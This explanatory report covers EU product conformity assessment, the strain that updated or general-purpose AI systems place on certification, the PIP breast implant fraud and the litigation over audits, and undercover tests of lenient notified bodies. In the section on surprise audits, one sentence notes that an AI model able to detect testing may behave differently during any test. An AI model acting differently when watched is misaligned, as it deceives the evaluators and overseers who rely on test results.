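# Product conformity assessment and general-purpose AI that changes after certification

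## How European product certification works and where changing AI strains it

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. The European Union requires it for toys, machinery, lifts, medical devices, radio equipment and many other goods before manufacturers may sell them, and goods that pass carry the CE mark. Manufacturers assess some goods themselves, but for others they must hire an outside assessor, known as a notified body. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends this model to high-risk AI systems, which must meet the Act's full product requirements because of how they are used or what product they are part of. Legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for these systems to late 2027 or 2028, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

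European product certification developed around goods that are finished when they leave the factory. It fits adaptive AI systems less easily, because their behaviour changes after release through updates, continued learning or replacement of the underlying model. The law therefore has to define when a system has changed so much that it no longer counts as the one that was assessed.

### One toy, from design to sale

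The maker of a wooden pull-along animal for one-year-olds starts from the essential requirements, which are the safety goals that the law sets. One of them is that no part of a toy for children under three may be small enough to swallow or inhale. The law deliberately gives no measurements. *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the standard handbook from the European Commission, explains that essential requirements set the result and leave the technical solution to the manufacturer. Assessors judge a product by the technical knowledge available when it goes on the market, so legislators need not rewrite the law whenever materials improve.

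The measurements come from harmonised standards. Three European standards organisations write these at the Commission's request, and the Commission checks them before citing them in the EU's Official Journal. For the wooden animal, the main standard is EN 71-1. A tester pulls on a wheel with a set force. If the wheel comes off and fits entirely inside a small cylinder that represents a toddler's throat, the toy fails.

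A toy that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that it meets the essential requirements, but only "to the extent that those requirements are covered", according to the 2025 toy regulation reproduced in EdLaw's *Conformity, CE marking and the digital product passport*. The maker must still assess the toy's risks before choosing a standard, and it remains responsible for hazards that the standard's writers never considered. Instead of following the standard, it may prove safety another way, which usually costs more. Member states and the European Parliament can challenge a standard they think too weak.

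For toys, the standards also determine who assesses the product. Under internal control, the manufacturer compiles the technical documentation and checks its own production, with no outside involvement. CECheck's *Toy Safety Regulation (EU) 2025/2509*, a compliance guide, describes this as the route for the great majority of toys. A notified body must examine the toy where no cited standard exists, where the standards leave some essential requirements uncovered, or where the manufacturer has applied them only in part. Such gaps in the standards are common in new fields, so products in those fields are more likely to need outside assessment. Ashton, in *European product act* (2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, notes that the Commission criticised the slow delivery of standards in its own evaluation.

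The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the product's compliance, and puts on the CE mark itself, since no authority awards it. For toys, a digital product passport will replace the paper declaration under a new regulation, most of which applies from 1 August 2030 (Baker McKenzie, 2026), but the sequence of steps stays much the same.

After sale, a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products already on the market, can test the toy and order its correction, withdrawal or recall, but it will probably never check this one. National authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, according to figures that Ashton collects, and the Commission calls that level of surveillance insufficient. Between April and June 2025, authorities examined toys and small electronic devices on four large online marketplaces. They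 found 55% in breach of the rules, and laboratory tests found 84% dangerous. The authorities had picked these imports because they expected problems, so the figures are not representative of toys in general, but they do suggest that the system relies heavily on what happens before sale. In September 2026 the Commission was drafting a law with a market surveillance fee and centralised enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026).

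### Notified bodies and what they certify

A notified body is usually a private company. A member state's notifying authority designates it to assess certain kinds of product and notifies the Commission. The manufacturer picks the body, signs a contract with it and pays its fees. The notifying authority supervises the body and can suspend or withdraw its designation.

Accreditation usually adds another layer of oversight behind the notifying authority. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain that each country has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that assesses and monitors the private assessors. They work for the German body, so they know the system from the inside but also have a stake in it. They also report that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private firms that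 have contracts with the companies they assess. The usual defence is that private bodies have laboratories and specialists that few ministries could maintain for every kind of product, and that public supervision keeps them honest, but this depends on how good the supervision is. The European Commission describes the system as a chain, from factory testing through assessors and accreditation to market surveillance, and accepts that one weak link puts all of it at risk.

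What the notified body certifies varies widely by procedure. EU law offers eight standard procedures, called modules and lettered A to H, and each product law selects from them. Module A is internal control. In module B, EU-type examination, the notified body studies the technical design, usually with a specimen, and certifies the type. The certificate covers the design but does not show that each unit produced matches the specimen, so the law pairs module B with some control of production.

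One such control is sample testing. The body, or a laboratory under its responsibility, takes finished units and checks them against the approved type. This catches careless manufacture, within the limits of the sample, because units from one production line resemble each other.

A notified body can also certify a company's quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for designing, making, testing and changing its products. Auditors visit the company, read its records and check whether it follows those procedures. This is often the practical choice for mass production, because nobody can certify each item separately. However, auditors may spend most of their time on records and see little of the product, so the most demanding variant, module H1, adds an examination of the design.

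Copies of a software program are identical, so testing a sample of copies adds almost nothing to testing one. A design examination covers only the version that the assessor saw. A certificate for the quality management system can remain valid after the next release because it covers how the company handles changes, but assurance about version 12 may then rest on an audit of how the company produced version 3. The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies largely mirrors module H1.

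### From the New Approach to the New Legislative Framework

European legislators used to write technical specifications into the directives themselves, and until 1986 every member state had to agree to them. Officials now call this the Old Approach. An alternative emerged from *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), a case about a French liqueur. The Court of Justice held that a country may keep out goods lawfully sold elsewhere in the Community only for a few weighty reasons. Officials concluded that common laws did not need to cover more than the essentials.

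On 7 May 1985 the Council of Ministers adopted this "New Approach", in which the law sets essential requirements, voluntary standards supply the details, and products that meet the standards are presumed to meet the requirements. In the first negotiations, governments would not trust certificates from assessors they did not know, so in 1989 and 1990 the Council added common assessment procedures, which later developed into today's modules. About 27 directives followed this pattern, compared with roughly 700 of the older kind for industrial products, but each of the 27 covered a whole class of hazards and often an entire industry.

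The New Legislative Framework of 2008 revised and extended the earlier system. One of its two main acts, Regulation 765/2008, gave accreditation and market surveillance a legal basis. The other, Decision 768/2008, is a template of standard definitions, duties and modules that becomes binding only when legislators copy it into a particular law. They copied much of it into the AI Act. The framework gave more weight than its predecessor to what happens after sale, but the Commission's 2022 evaluation, as Ashton summarises it, still found a focus on when a product first reaches the market. The evaluators were concerned with recycling and repair, but their point also applies, largely unchanged, to software.

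### When a modified product counts as new

Products did change after sale before anyone put software in them, and the European Commission has a test for this in the Blue Guide. A product that has undergone important changes counts as new if three conditions hold together:

1. The change alters its original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has risen.
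3. Someone makes the product available on the market, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that step.

Whoever made the changes then becomes the manufacturer, takes on all the duties of one, and must put the product through conformity assessment. The new manufacturer may reuse old test results for any aspect of the product that it can show the changes did not affect.

A repaired product does not count as new if it stays within the use and range of performance foreseen at the design stage. This applies even when the spare part performs better than the original because of technical progress.

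The Commission applies the same three conditions to software updates, and treats an update as maintenance if it does not change the product in such a way that compliance "may be affected". An update that might affect compliance but does not demonstrably raise the risk therefore counts as neither maintenance nor a new product. The third condition, "making available", is also hard to apply to software. It suits a refurbished machine that someone sells again, but its meaning is less clear when a company updates a device that its customer has owned for two years.

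The test has only persuasive force. The Commission states that only the legislation is binding and that the Court of Justice has the final say on what it means. In *EU's new Blue Guide*, the law firm Noerr objects that the Commission sometimes stretches legal definitions beyond their wording in the name of interpretation. But legislators have since adopted similar language. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, a change should count as substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it in its risk assessment and it may put the product out of compliance (European Union, 2024). The AI Act's own definition of substantial modification also depends on whether the change was foreseen in the original assessment.

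Whether a change requires reassessment therefore depends heavily on what counts as "foreseen". CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that providers (the AI Act's term for those who develop and market a system) can choose how broadly to draw the first assessment. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but spares them reassessments later, which gives them a reason to include as many future changes as an assessor will allow.

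### Four kinds of change in AI

The wooden animal's route to market relies on three assumptions that are obvious for such a simple object. It doesn't change, so an assessment made at first sale remains true afterwards. It has an intended purpose, which its maker states, and assessors judge it for that use under reasonably foreseeable conditions. Its behaviour also falls within a range that someone can test. The European Commission regards the New Approach as suitable only for products that are similar enough to share common requirements and whose hazards lend themselves to standardisation.

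An update by the provider strains the first of these, the fixed object. In one of CERRE's invented but realistic examples, the provider of a tool that estimates the risk of surgery recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. This is the easiest kind of change for certification to handle, because the provider can test the new version before anyone uses it. The difficulty is deciding how much to test. An engineer can explain why new paint on a toy doesn't affect the strength of its wheels. But retraining a neural network may change a large share of its internal numbers at once, and better results for one group of patients can come with worse results for another. The permission to reuse old results for unaffected aspects then helps less, because the provider may have to rerun the old tests to find out which aspects are unaffected.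 If releases come every few weeks, the cost of testing adds up.

When a system continues learning in use, there may be no new version to test. The system adjusts itself to the data it meets, so two copies that were identical on the day of sale can behave differently a month later. Certification no longer has a fixed object to assess, and confidence in a testable range is weaker because the system may no longer behave as it did in the tests before sale. The Blue Guide's test also depends on a change that a person carried out. Here the change has no clear date, and the data behind it come from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system professionally, which may not know that it is changing anything. A provider can set limits on the learning in advance and have them assessed, which the AI Act allows. Whether limiting what a system may learn from also limits what it may do is a technical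 question, and the answer will differ from one system to the next.

Many AI products now run on a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of tasks and that its supplier offers for use in many different systems. When the supplier replaces that model, the product changes, although the product's own provider may not have changed any code. The replacement resembles a better spare part in some ways, since it fills the same role, the intended purpose stays the same and performance improves. That is close to the case that the Commission exempts as repair. But a general-purpose model has no bounds comparable to those a data sheet gives for a replacement motor, and a newer model that scores higher on average may fail on inputs that the old one handled.

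European law holds the maker of a finished product responsible for all of it, and the European Commission warns that CE-marked components do not guarantee a compliant product. If a component has been through conformity assessment, the maker can build on that assessment. But a general-purpose model comes with no assessment for the particular use, so when the supplier replaces the model, the product's provider has to find out for itself how the replacement affects the product, often knowing little about how the supplier built it. Such a replacement strains the assumptions that the product is fixed and that its range of behaviour can be tested, and the supplier that made the change was not part of the original assessment.

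The last kind of change is a new use of a technically unchanged system, where the assumption that the system has a stated purpose no longer holds. CERRE imagines a university whose teachers use a general-purpose assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade the students' answers by hand against those solutions. Certain uses of AI in education are high-risk under the Act. It is hard to say whether this is one of them, and there is no earlier assessment to compare it with, because nobody assessed the assistant for any particular purpose. CERRE worries that a low threshold for this kind of change would turn many ordinary deployers into providers of high-risk systems, with the corresponding duties. Its corporate members have an obvious interest in that argument, but the concern is fair for a school or a small firm. With a high threshold, a tool could come to influence grades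 or hiring decisions without ever having passed an assessment for that use.

New uses can also arise without anyone choosing them. Suppose the assistant's provider adds the ability to plan and to operate other software, and an organisation connects the assistant to its internal systems. The assistant might then contribute to a high-risk purpose, such as sorting job applicants, although no one deployed it for that. CERRE considers the AI Act's rule on changed purposes poorly suited to this case, because the rule presupposes a deliberate decision about what the system is for. The provider and the organisation each contributed to the new purpose, but either could argue that it was not responsible.

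## How PIP's breast implants passed announced audits

A manufacturer may also deliberately change a certified product and hide the change from its assessor. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) obtained certificates for breast implants containing medical silicone gel. It then filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it mixed from industrial ingredients. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory about once a year, by appointment, and kept the certificates in force until 2010.

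PIP sold its silicone implants in 71 countries, according to the official review of the affair by AFSSAPS, then the French agency for the safety of health products (*Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities*, 2012). The Republic, an American newspaper, reported that hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. After the affair, European legislators required notified bodies to make occasional unannounced visits to medical device makers. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing such visits only when the notified body has a specific reason.

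### What TÜV Rheinland certified

Under the 1993 medical devices directive, PIP followed the full quality assurance procedure, which combines an audit of the quality management system with periodic return visits. TÜV Rheinland issued the first certificate in October 1997 and extended it to silicone gel implants in June 1999.

In 2003 the Commission moved breast implants into class III, the highest risk class, so TÜV Rheinland had to examine the design file as well. TÜV Rheinland approved the design in March 2004, which meant PIP's implants had been through the equivalent of module H1.

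The file listed the filling as NuSil MED3-6300, a gel that the American company NuSil developed for implants. The implant maker mixes its two components in a ratio of three to one, and they react to form a soft network that traps silicone oil. PIP had to declare any change in raw materials to TÜV Rheinland before making it.

PIP's own gel was at least 90% plain silicone oil, which the company bought from distributors of industrial chemicals. PIP added about 8% of a second oil and 1 to 2% of a compound that the electronics industry uses to protect components. It had no written procedure for making the gel. French laboratories later found that the gel had barely set and varied widely from batch to batch. It irritated tissue in tests on rabbits, and the shells of the textured implants failed a stretching test. Cancer experts whom the government consulted found no sign that the implants raised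 the risk of cancer, but warned of early ruptures.

### How the gel stayed hidden

AFSSAPS lists 13 audits by TÜV Rheinland between October 1996 and January 2010, the first a visit before certification. Mas told inspectors that he had always used his own gel in the smooth and textured implants, but criminal investigators dated its first use to October 2002. Even if the fraud began only then, six audits took place during it. TÜV Rheinland found the quality system compliant every time, most recently seven weeks before the fraud came to light.

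When PIP's employees had notice of an audit, they hid the undeclared gel. The company also deleted purchases of the gel's ingredients from its purchasing database. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the auditors received extensive documentation of the declared gel: the design file, batch records and manufacturing instructions. An auditor who compares a company's records with its procedures will find little wrong if someone has written the records to match.

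However, PIP never falsified its records of NuSil gel purchases, according to a 2023 ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*). These purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought none, although it made about 20,000 silicone implants that year. An implant typically holds a few hundred grams of gel, so making that many with NuSil gel would have required several tonnes from old stock.

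### What the French authorities knew

In August 1996, the French health ministry received anonymous letters and faxes accusing PIP of failing to report incidents and recalls. Inspectors visited the factory that autumn and confirmed that PIP had reported no incidents to the authorities. They also found that it tested few finished implants, and they questioned how well it sealed the shells. The ministry suspended one saline-filled model and lifted the suspension in April 1997.

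AFSSAPS took over responsibility for medical devices in 1999. In December 2000 it suspended PIP's silicone implants because the company had supplied too little evidence on leakage and on how the body would tolerate the filling. It lifted the suspension four months later, after PIP sent further test reports. In June 2001 its inspectors visited the factory, criticised the quality assurance of raw materials and found one batch in which PIP had mixed the two NuSil components in a ratio of 2.7 to 1. PIP attributed this to a weighing error and withdrew the batch. In December AFSSAPS closed the matter, writing "All the deviations in this report are resolved".

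The agency also tested five implants in a laboratory and found only NuSil gel. But it had asked PIP to send the implants in June 2001, more than a year before the fraud began, according to investigators. Because PIP selected the sample, the results were weak evidence about the rest of its production, and a test from 2001 could not cover implants made in 2003.

No French inspector returned for almost nine years. AFSSAPS had five to nine medical device inspectors in that period, for a market of nearly two million products and several thousand companies. It left routine checks to TÜV Rheinland but did not receive the audit reports, because the directive did not require notified bodies to send them automatically.

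Foreign authorities and courts held other information about PIP. The US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP in May 2000 and sent it a warning letter about its manufacturing practices. The French authorities did not know about the letter. Twenty-eight complainants in England alleged in May 2006 that the shells of PIP's implants were too weak. As far as AFSSAPS could establish, nobody told the British health authorities about these allegations.

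The remaining warnings came from surgeons, whose reports to AFSSAPS about PIP's silicone implants numbered 8 in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009. Until 2009, PIP's rupture rate looked much like its competitors' in the reports the agency received, but many reports did not reach it. AFSSAPS's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* notes in its executive summary that reports after the scandal broke were 11 times as numerous as in the nine years before, and that many concerned ruptures from 2008 and 2009. One surgeon who had written in November 2008 got no reply until March 2010.

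In November 2009, an expert adviser passed AFSSAPS a tip-off with photographs of raw-material containers that did not come from NuSil. The agency summoned PIP, found inconsistencies in its answers and decided to inspect. It gave PIP five days' notice because its inspection department did not yet suspect fraud. The day before the visit, the inspector received a photograph of containers of industrial silicone. The inspection team discovered the fraud on 17 March 2010, the second day of the visit.

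AFSSAPS suspended the implants on 29 March, PIP went into liquidation the next day, and TÜV Rheinland withdrew all its certificates on 6 April. French courts later convicted PIP's managers of aggravated deception and fraud. Mas received a four-year prison sentence and died in 2019 (Euronews, 2021).

### The duty to act on evidence

With PIP insolvent, patients and distributors sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland. One patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the substitution. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that the purpose of certification was to get products onto the market lawfully, not to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough as long as nobody suspected anything.

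The German Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required of a notified body. The *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* began with the directive's wording, which obliged notified bodies to inspect the manufacturer's premises and return periodically, but stated only that they "may" pay unannounced visits. They therefore had no general duty to arrive unannounced, test devices or examine business records.

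Their discretion was limited, however, because a notified body had to suspend or withdraw a certificate if the manufacturer no longer met the requirements. That duty would have been worthless if the body could ignore signs of noncompliance. The Court concluded that notified bodies have "a duty to be alert" and must take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations if they face evidence that a device may not comply.

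The judges also disagreed with the German appeal court about whom certification serves. Notified bodies take part in certification to protect the end users of medical devices, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017). But national law determines when a patient can claim damages from a notified body, so courts in different countries could still reach different results. In June 2017 the German court dismissed Schmitt's claim because it saw no finding that TÜV Rheinland had faced such evidence.

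French courts disagreed among themselves for a decade:

| Date | Court | Decision on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable to distributors and several hundred patients |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence court of appeal | Not at fault |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | Liable in two further cases |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 decision annulled, new hearing in Paris |
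| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence court of appeal | Liable, 13,456 claims admissible |
| May 2021 | Paris court of appeal | Liable, but only from September 2006 to April 2010 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Liability upheld, remaining questions sent to Lyon |

In 2015 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence held that TÜV Rheinland had "fulfilled its obligations", according to DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015). Six years later the same court decided the opposite. In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), it explained that the auditors should have compared the gel that PIP bought with the implants it made. The mismatch would have warranted surprise visits, which would have revealed that PIP was hiding the gel.

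TÜV Rheinland replied that this reasoning was circular. Under the Schmitt ruling, a notified body has to examine business records only if it already has evidence of non-compliance, and here the supposed evidence was in those records. The company also said that the comparison was much harder than it sounds. PIP bought many materials, including other NuSil products, and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to identify the relevant orders and implants, work out how much gel those implants needed, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders.

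TÜV Rheinland says the other warning signs were no more useful, because the American authorities had not told it of their decisions, surgeons' reports did not go to notified bodies, and PIP's rupture rate stayed around 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, in line with other makers. It also stresses that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud. After the 2018 ruling, it called the fraud "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018), and its lawyer suggested that claimants had picked it as a scapegoat because it was solvent.

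The Cour de cassation accepted the Schmitt test and still found against TÜV Rheinland, relying on the fact that its auditors had inspected PIP's purchasing department during audits between November 2004 and February 2009. TÜV Rheinland's staff had also told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. The German courts had found instead that TÜV Rheinland never inspected business records. On the French facts, the argument about circularity is much weaker, because the auditors were already looking at the records that contained the evidence. The difficulty of an exact comparison also matters less when purchases for a whole year are zero. The court treated the other warning signs as unnecessary to its decision, so it did not settle how many complaints or foreign warnings would be enough.

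The Cour de cassation partly annulled the 2021 judgment from Aix. The appeal judges had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for certificates from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors could have spotted the missing purchases only in November 2004. The Cour de cassation also annulled the Paris court's time limit and a Versailles court of appeal decision that had rejected claims, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. All these cases went to the Lyon court of appeal, whose judgments the parties can also appeal. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) summarises two rulings, from January and June 2024, in which the Cour de cassation again looked to facts that could have revealed the defect.

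Compensation has come slowly. In 2017 the Toulon court awarded each claimant €3,000 as an advance, pending medical assessments. In early 2023 the Aix court set final amounts for 13 women, averaging €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). More than 6,000 others had already lost in Aix because their documents did not show they had received the certified model, and the Cour de cassation dismissed appeals by claimants the lower courts had rejected.

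### Unannounced audits after 2013

In September 2013, without waiting for the courts, the Commission adopted a regulation on how member states designate and supervise notified bodies. The regulation brought experts from other countries and from the Commission into that process. In a recommendation issued the same day, the Commission asked notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years, and more often if the devices were high-risk or there were grounds for suspicion. At least two auditors should spend at least a day there. They should take a recently made device, preferably from the running production line, and compare it with the technical documentation.

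The recommendation created no new legal obligations, but member states could use it to judge their notified bodies' work. Team-NB (2015), an association of notified bodies for medical devices, published a consensus paper on product tests during these visits. The paper's working group included assessors and people from Siemens, Fujifilm and an industry association. Manufacturers know which tests are practical on a factory floor, but they have an interest in keeping the tests light.

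*Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (European Parliament and Council, 2017), the Medical Devices Regulation, then made such visits compulsory. Since it began to apply in May 2021, a notified body that certifies a manufacturer's quality system must audit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years, at random times and under a plan that it keeps secret. This minimum frequency is lower than in the 2013 recommendation. The notified body may extend these audits to suppliers. It must test a sample of finished devices, or a sample from the production process, against the technical documentation, and it must set the sampling criteria before the visit. It may also sample devices from the market, in addition to these samples or instead of them.

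For class III devices, the regulation also requires the notified body to test the materials essential to the device's integrity during ordinary surveillance. Where appropriate, the body must also check that the quantities of material bought match the number of devices made. TÜV Rheinland argued in the PIP case that it had no duty to make this comparison, which can be done even when an audit is announced.

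From September 2010, after the PIP fraud, AFSSAPS inspected the other makers of silicone implants on the French market and had its laboratories test samples. Of six manufacturers, two received formal notices to comply, and a third received a draft restriction because it had made major changes without telling its notified body. None of these companies had done what PIP did, and all of them promised corrections that let their implants stay on sale. Still, the third case shows that undeclared changes were not limited to PIP. Six companies are too few to estimate a general rate, but the results give some support for taking samples and comparing them with the file at both announced and unannounced visits.

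### What a surprise visit can catch

Unannounced visits work best when a manufacturer departs from its documented process and hides this during scheduled audits. Auditors who arrive on an ordinary working day can see drums of the wrong oil in the mixing room, workers following an undocumented recipe, or devices on the line that contain an undeclared material. Laboratory tests can then confirm what the auditors saw.

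AFSSAPS doubted in 2012 that even an unannounced inspection would have uncovered such a well-organised fraud at PIP, but the French courts later held that it necessarily would have, because employees hid the gel only after they learned of an audit. The courts had better evidence because they could draw on the criminal investigation, while AFSSAPS worked from official archives. The agency was also reviewing its own record, which included almost nine years without an inspection. But "necessarily" may be too strong, because auditors who had overlooked a year without gel purchases might also have overlooked a drum, unless they took an implant away for analysis.

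Unannounced audits are less useful against concealment that never stops. A manufacturer that does the forbidden work at a second site, or keeps two sets of books all year, has nothing extra to hide when auditors arrive. But this costs more than hiding drums for three days a year, so unannounced audits may deter some fraud that they would not detect.

Surprise audits cannot detect some other problems. If an approved design is itself unsafe, every sample will match the file and the audit will find nothing wrong. Implants can also rupture years after surgery in ways that no factory test predicts, so reports from surgeons matter. An AI model that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently during any test, announced or not. For ordinary software, the nearest equivalent of a surprise visit is to compare the version customers are running with the one in the file.

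### The proposal to require a cause

In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the Medical Devices Regulation. Among other changes, notified bodies would carry out unannounced audits only "for cause", meaning for a specific reason. Across 20,555 certificates, the Commission expects savings of 30 to 70%, with a median case of about €126 million a year, or roughly €6,100 per certificate. The European Parliament and the Council must both agree before the five-year rule changes.

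One argument for the proposal is that expert auditors are scarce. Two auditors who spend a day at a well-run company cannot spend it on a suspicious one or on a new device that patients are waiting for. Small manufacturers also have to pay for visits and product tests, even if they have never given cause for concern. The PIP case offers some support for the proposal, because the inspection that exposed the fraud was a response to evidence. AFSSAPS had the rupture reports and the photographs, knew what to look for, and found it on the second day of an announced visit.

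But the evidence came late and did not go to the notified body. In the first five years of the fraud, AFSSAPS received fewer than a dozen reports from surgeons in most years, and the rupture rate looked normal. The one clear sign available to TÜV Rheinland was the missing gel purchases, and its auditors did not act on it. A for-cause rule would have left the decision to make a surprise visit to those same auditors. A rule requiring one at least every five years would have led to a visit by October 2007, more than two years before the fraud ended.

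The proposal would return the law to something close to Schmitt, under which a notified body must act on evidence but need not carry out unannounced audits to look for it. That position is easier to defend now than in 2004, because ordinary surveillance now includes a check on quantities of material, which could give the body cause for an unannounced audit. The proposal would also make that check much more important, and a manufacturer could defeat it by also falsifying its purchase records.

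The estimate of savings does not measure how much protection would be lost. To measure that, the Commission would need to know how often random visits have uncovered serious discrepancies that scheduled audits missed, and in which kinds of device. Without those figures, a uniform rule for all certified devices is hard to justify. If a manufacturer secretly changes the material in an implant, that material can stay in a patient's body for years, and removing it takes another operation. In 2012, AFSSAPS recommended that public inspectors make unannounced visits every year to the makers of the riskiest devices, take samples, and reconcile raw materials with finished products.

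## Fake implants and the choice of a lenient notified body

PIP deceived a notified body that had worked with the company for years. A manufacturer with a doubtful product can instead look for a body that will review it leniently, which critics call notified-body shopping. The practice is hard to study because manufacturers have no reason to admit it and outsiders rarely learn which products a body has turned away. Much of the direct evidence comes from journalists who tried to get fake implants approved.

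### A hip with bad test results

In 2012 the BMJ, a British medical journal, and the newspaper The Daily Telegraph made up a hip replacement called the Changi TMH. They modelled it on a metal-on-metal hip that its maker had recalled for safety reasons in 2010. Their dossier openly reported tests in which the hip released potentially toxic levels of metal ions into the body.

Reporters posing as staff of a Chinese manufacturer asked 14 of the 78 notified bodies for medical devices, in five countries, about prices and procedures. They eventually submitted the dossier to one of them. Godlee, the journal's editor, wrote in *Undercover action* (2012) that this body was happy with the design and would approve the hip implant once it received manufacturing documents and visited the factory. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* places the provisional approval in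 Slovakia and mentions another in the Czech Republic. Godlee describes only one submission, so the Czech approval may have been a looser assurance.

In the other conversations, the bodies competed for customers on price, speed and promised success rates, with quotes for a certificate ranging from €2,750 to €50,000, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), a press release from the BMJ. A Hungarian body said that its clients rarely, if ever, failed. An official at ITC, a Czech body, told the reporters that ITC was on the side of manufacturers, not patients, though ITC later said that it complied fully with the law. Only a few bodies would have insisted on a clinical study, and many could not say what form it should take. Four of the 14 bodies raised concerns about the implant, according to a second-hand summary of the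 investigation on the website Mesh Medical Device News Desk.

European rules bar notified bodies from advising manufacturers on how to get a certificate. In Seoul, ITC's representatives offered the reporters two companies, one that would assess the hip for $17,000 and another that would give advice for a further $12,000. An employee later said that the same people worked for both. He also thought European approval was easier to get than American, because the manufacturer pays the notified body, which therefore wants the application to succeed. A manager said that the office had never had a rejection, and a Slovak body's partner in Hong Kong claimed a success rate of 100%, according to The Daily Telegraph's *Faulty medical implants investigation* (2012). *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes the Seoul presentation as a sales pitch that all but guaranteed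 access to the European market. ITC Korea replied that the meeting was a private talk and that such talks include exaggeration.

The large inspection company SGS and the Hungarian health authority disputed the story more directly. A manager at SGS's Budapest office had allegedly advised the reporters on selling the Chinese hip under a European name. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that SGS told the newspaper that discussing own-brand labelling was proper and that its technical review would have caught the hip's problems. The Hungarian health authority investigated and concluded that the country's notified bodies knew the risks of such hips and had issued no certificate, signed no contract and made no offer, because they had too little data on the device. The Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding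 certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* presents this as clearing them of any breach.

These objections have some merit. Nobody issued a certificate, and the reporters had no factory to visit. They also chose which bodies to approach, so one acceptance does not show how many of the 78 would have done the same. Salespeople may promise what an assessor later refuses, and the reporters did not test SGS's technical review. But a factory visit mainly shows whether a company makes its product as the file describes. A specialist should have stopped this hip at the design review, and the only body that received the dossier was satisfied with the design.

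The association Team-NB acknowledged that the practices of three notified bodies might raise serious questions about patient safety. Its members already had a voluntary code of conduct, and in October 2012 they agreed to make it mandatory for themselves, according to *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article* (2015).

### Fruit netting as a surgical mesh

Two years later the Dutch consumer programme Radar tried a cruder test. One of its reporters, Jet Schouten, had received a letter from a woman in severe pain after surgeons implanted a plastic mesh to hold her prolapsed organs in place. Schouten found women with similar stories around the world, but the Dutch government told her it had received no complaints. Her team then bought a bag of mandarins, cut up the net and photographed it. They presented the pictures to assessors as a new mesh for prolapse surgery and filmed the meetings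 with a hidden camera. Schouten recalls in ICIJ's *How reporting on the medical device industry has changed* (2023) that the assessors saw no problem with selling it.

*Are we all just medical implant guinea pigs?*, in The Medical Republic, reports that the team supported the application with a fake literature review and a false claim that the netting was equivalent to meshes already on sale. The article names no company but says the body was in Austria. PMLive, a trade news site, also reports that one notified body was convinced, but a member of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, later spoke of several institutes and their lack of self-reflection. No account mentions a certificate, so this test also ended with an expression of willingness.

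The two tests probed different weaknesses. The hip dossier openly reported a dangerous result, so an assessor only had to read it and take it seriously. The mesh dossier was false, and an assessor could have exposed it only by doubting the documents, for example by asking for a sample or looking up the studies cited. Even a conscientious body might miss a good forgery, but this was not a good one. The claim of equivalence also needed checking more than any other part of the file, because it replaced evidence from patients.

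Equivalence claims were common for real implants. ICIJ's *Medical Devices Harm Patients Worldwide As Governments Fail On Safety* reported in 2018 on a 2016 email between senior German and Danish health officials. According to the email, regulators had no clinical data on about 90% of the highest-risk devices, because assessors had judged them similar enough to existing products. The figure is an estimate from correspondence and describes what data regulators held, but it suggests that the equivalence claim for the fruit net followed common practice.

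Radar also filmed secretly at a training course run by BSI, a large British notified body. BSI called the footage, under three minutes from a three-day course, heavily edited and misleading. In the same reply, Radar's *Reactie*, BSI wrote that it knew from manufacturers that had transferred to it of "variable application of the requirements by a few Notified Bodies". BSI competes with those bodies, so it has a reason to criticise them, but it was also in a good position to know because transferring customers bring their old certificates and files.

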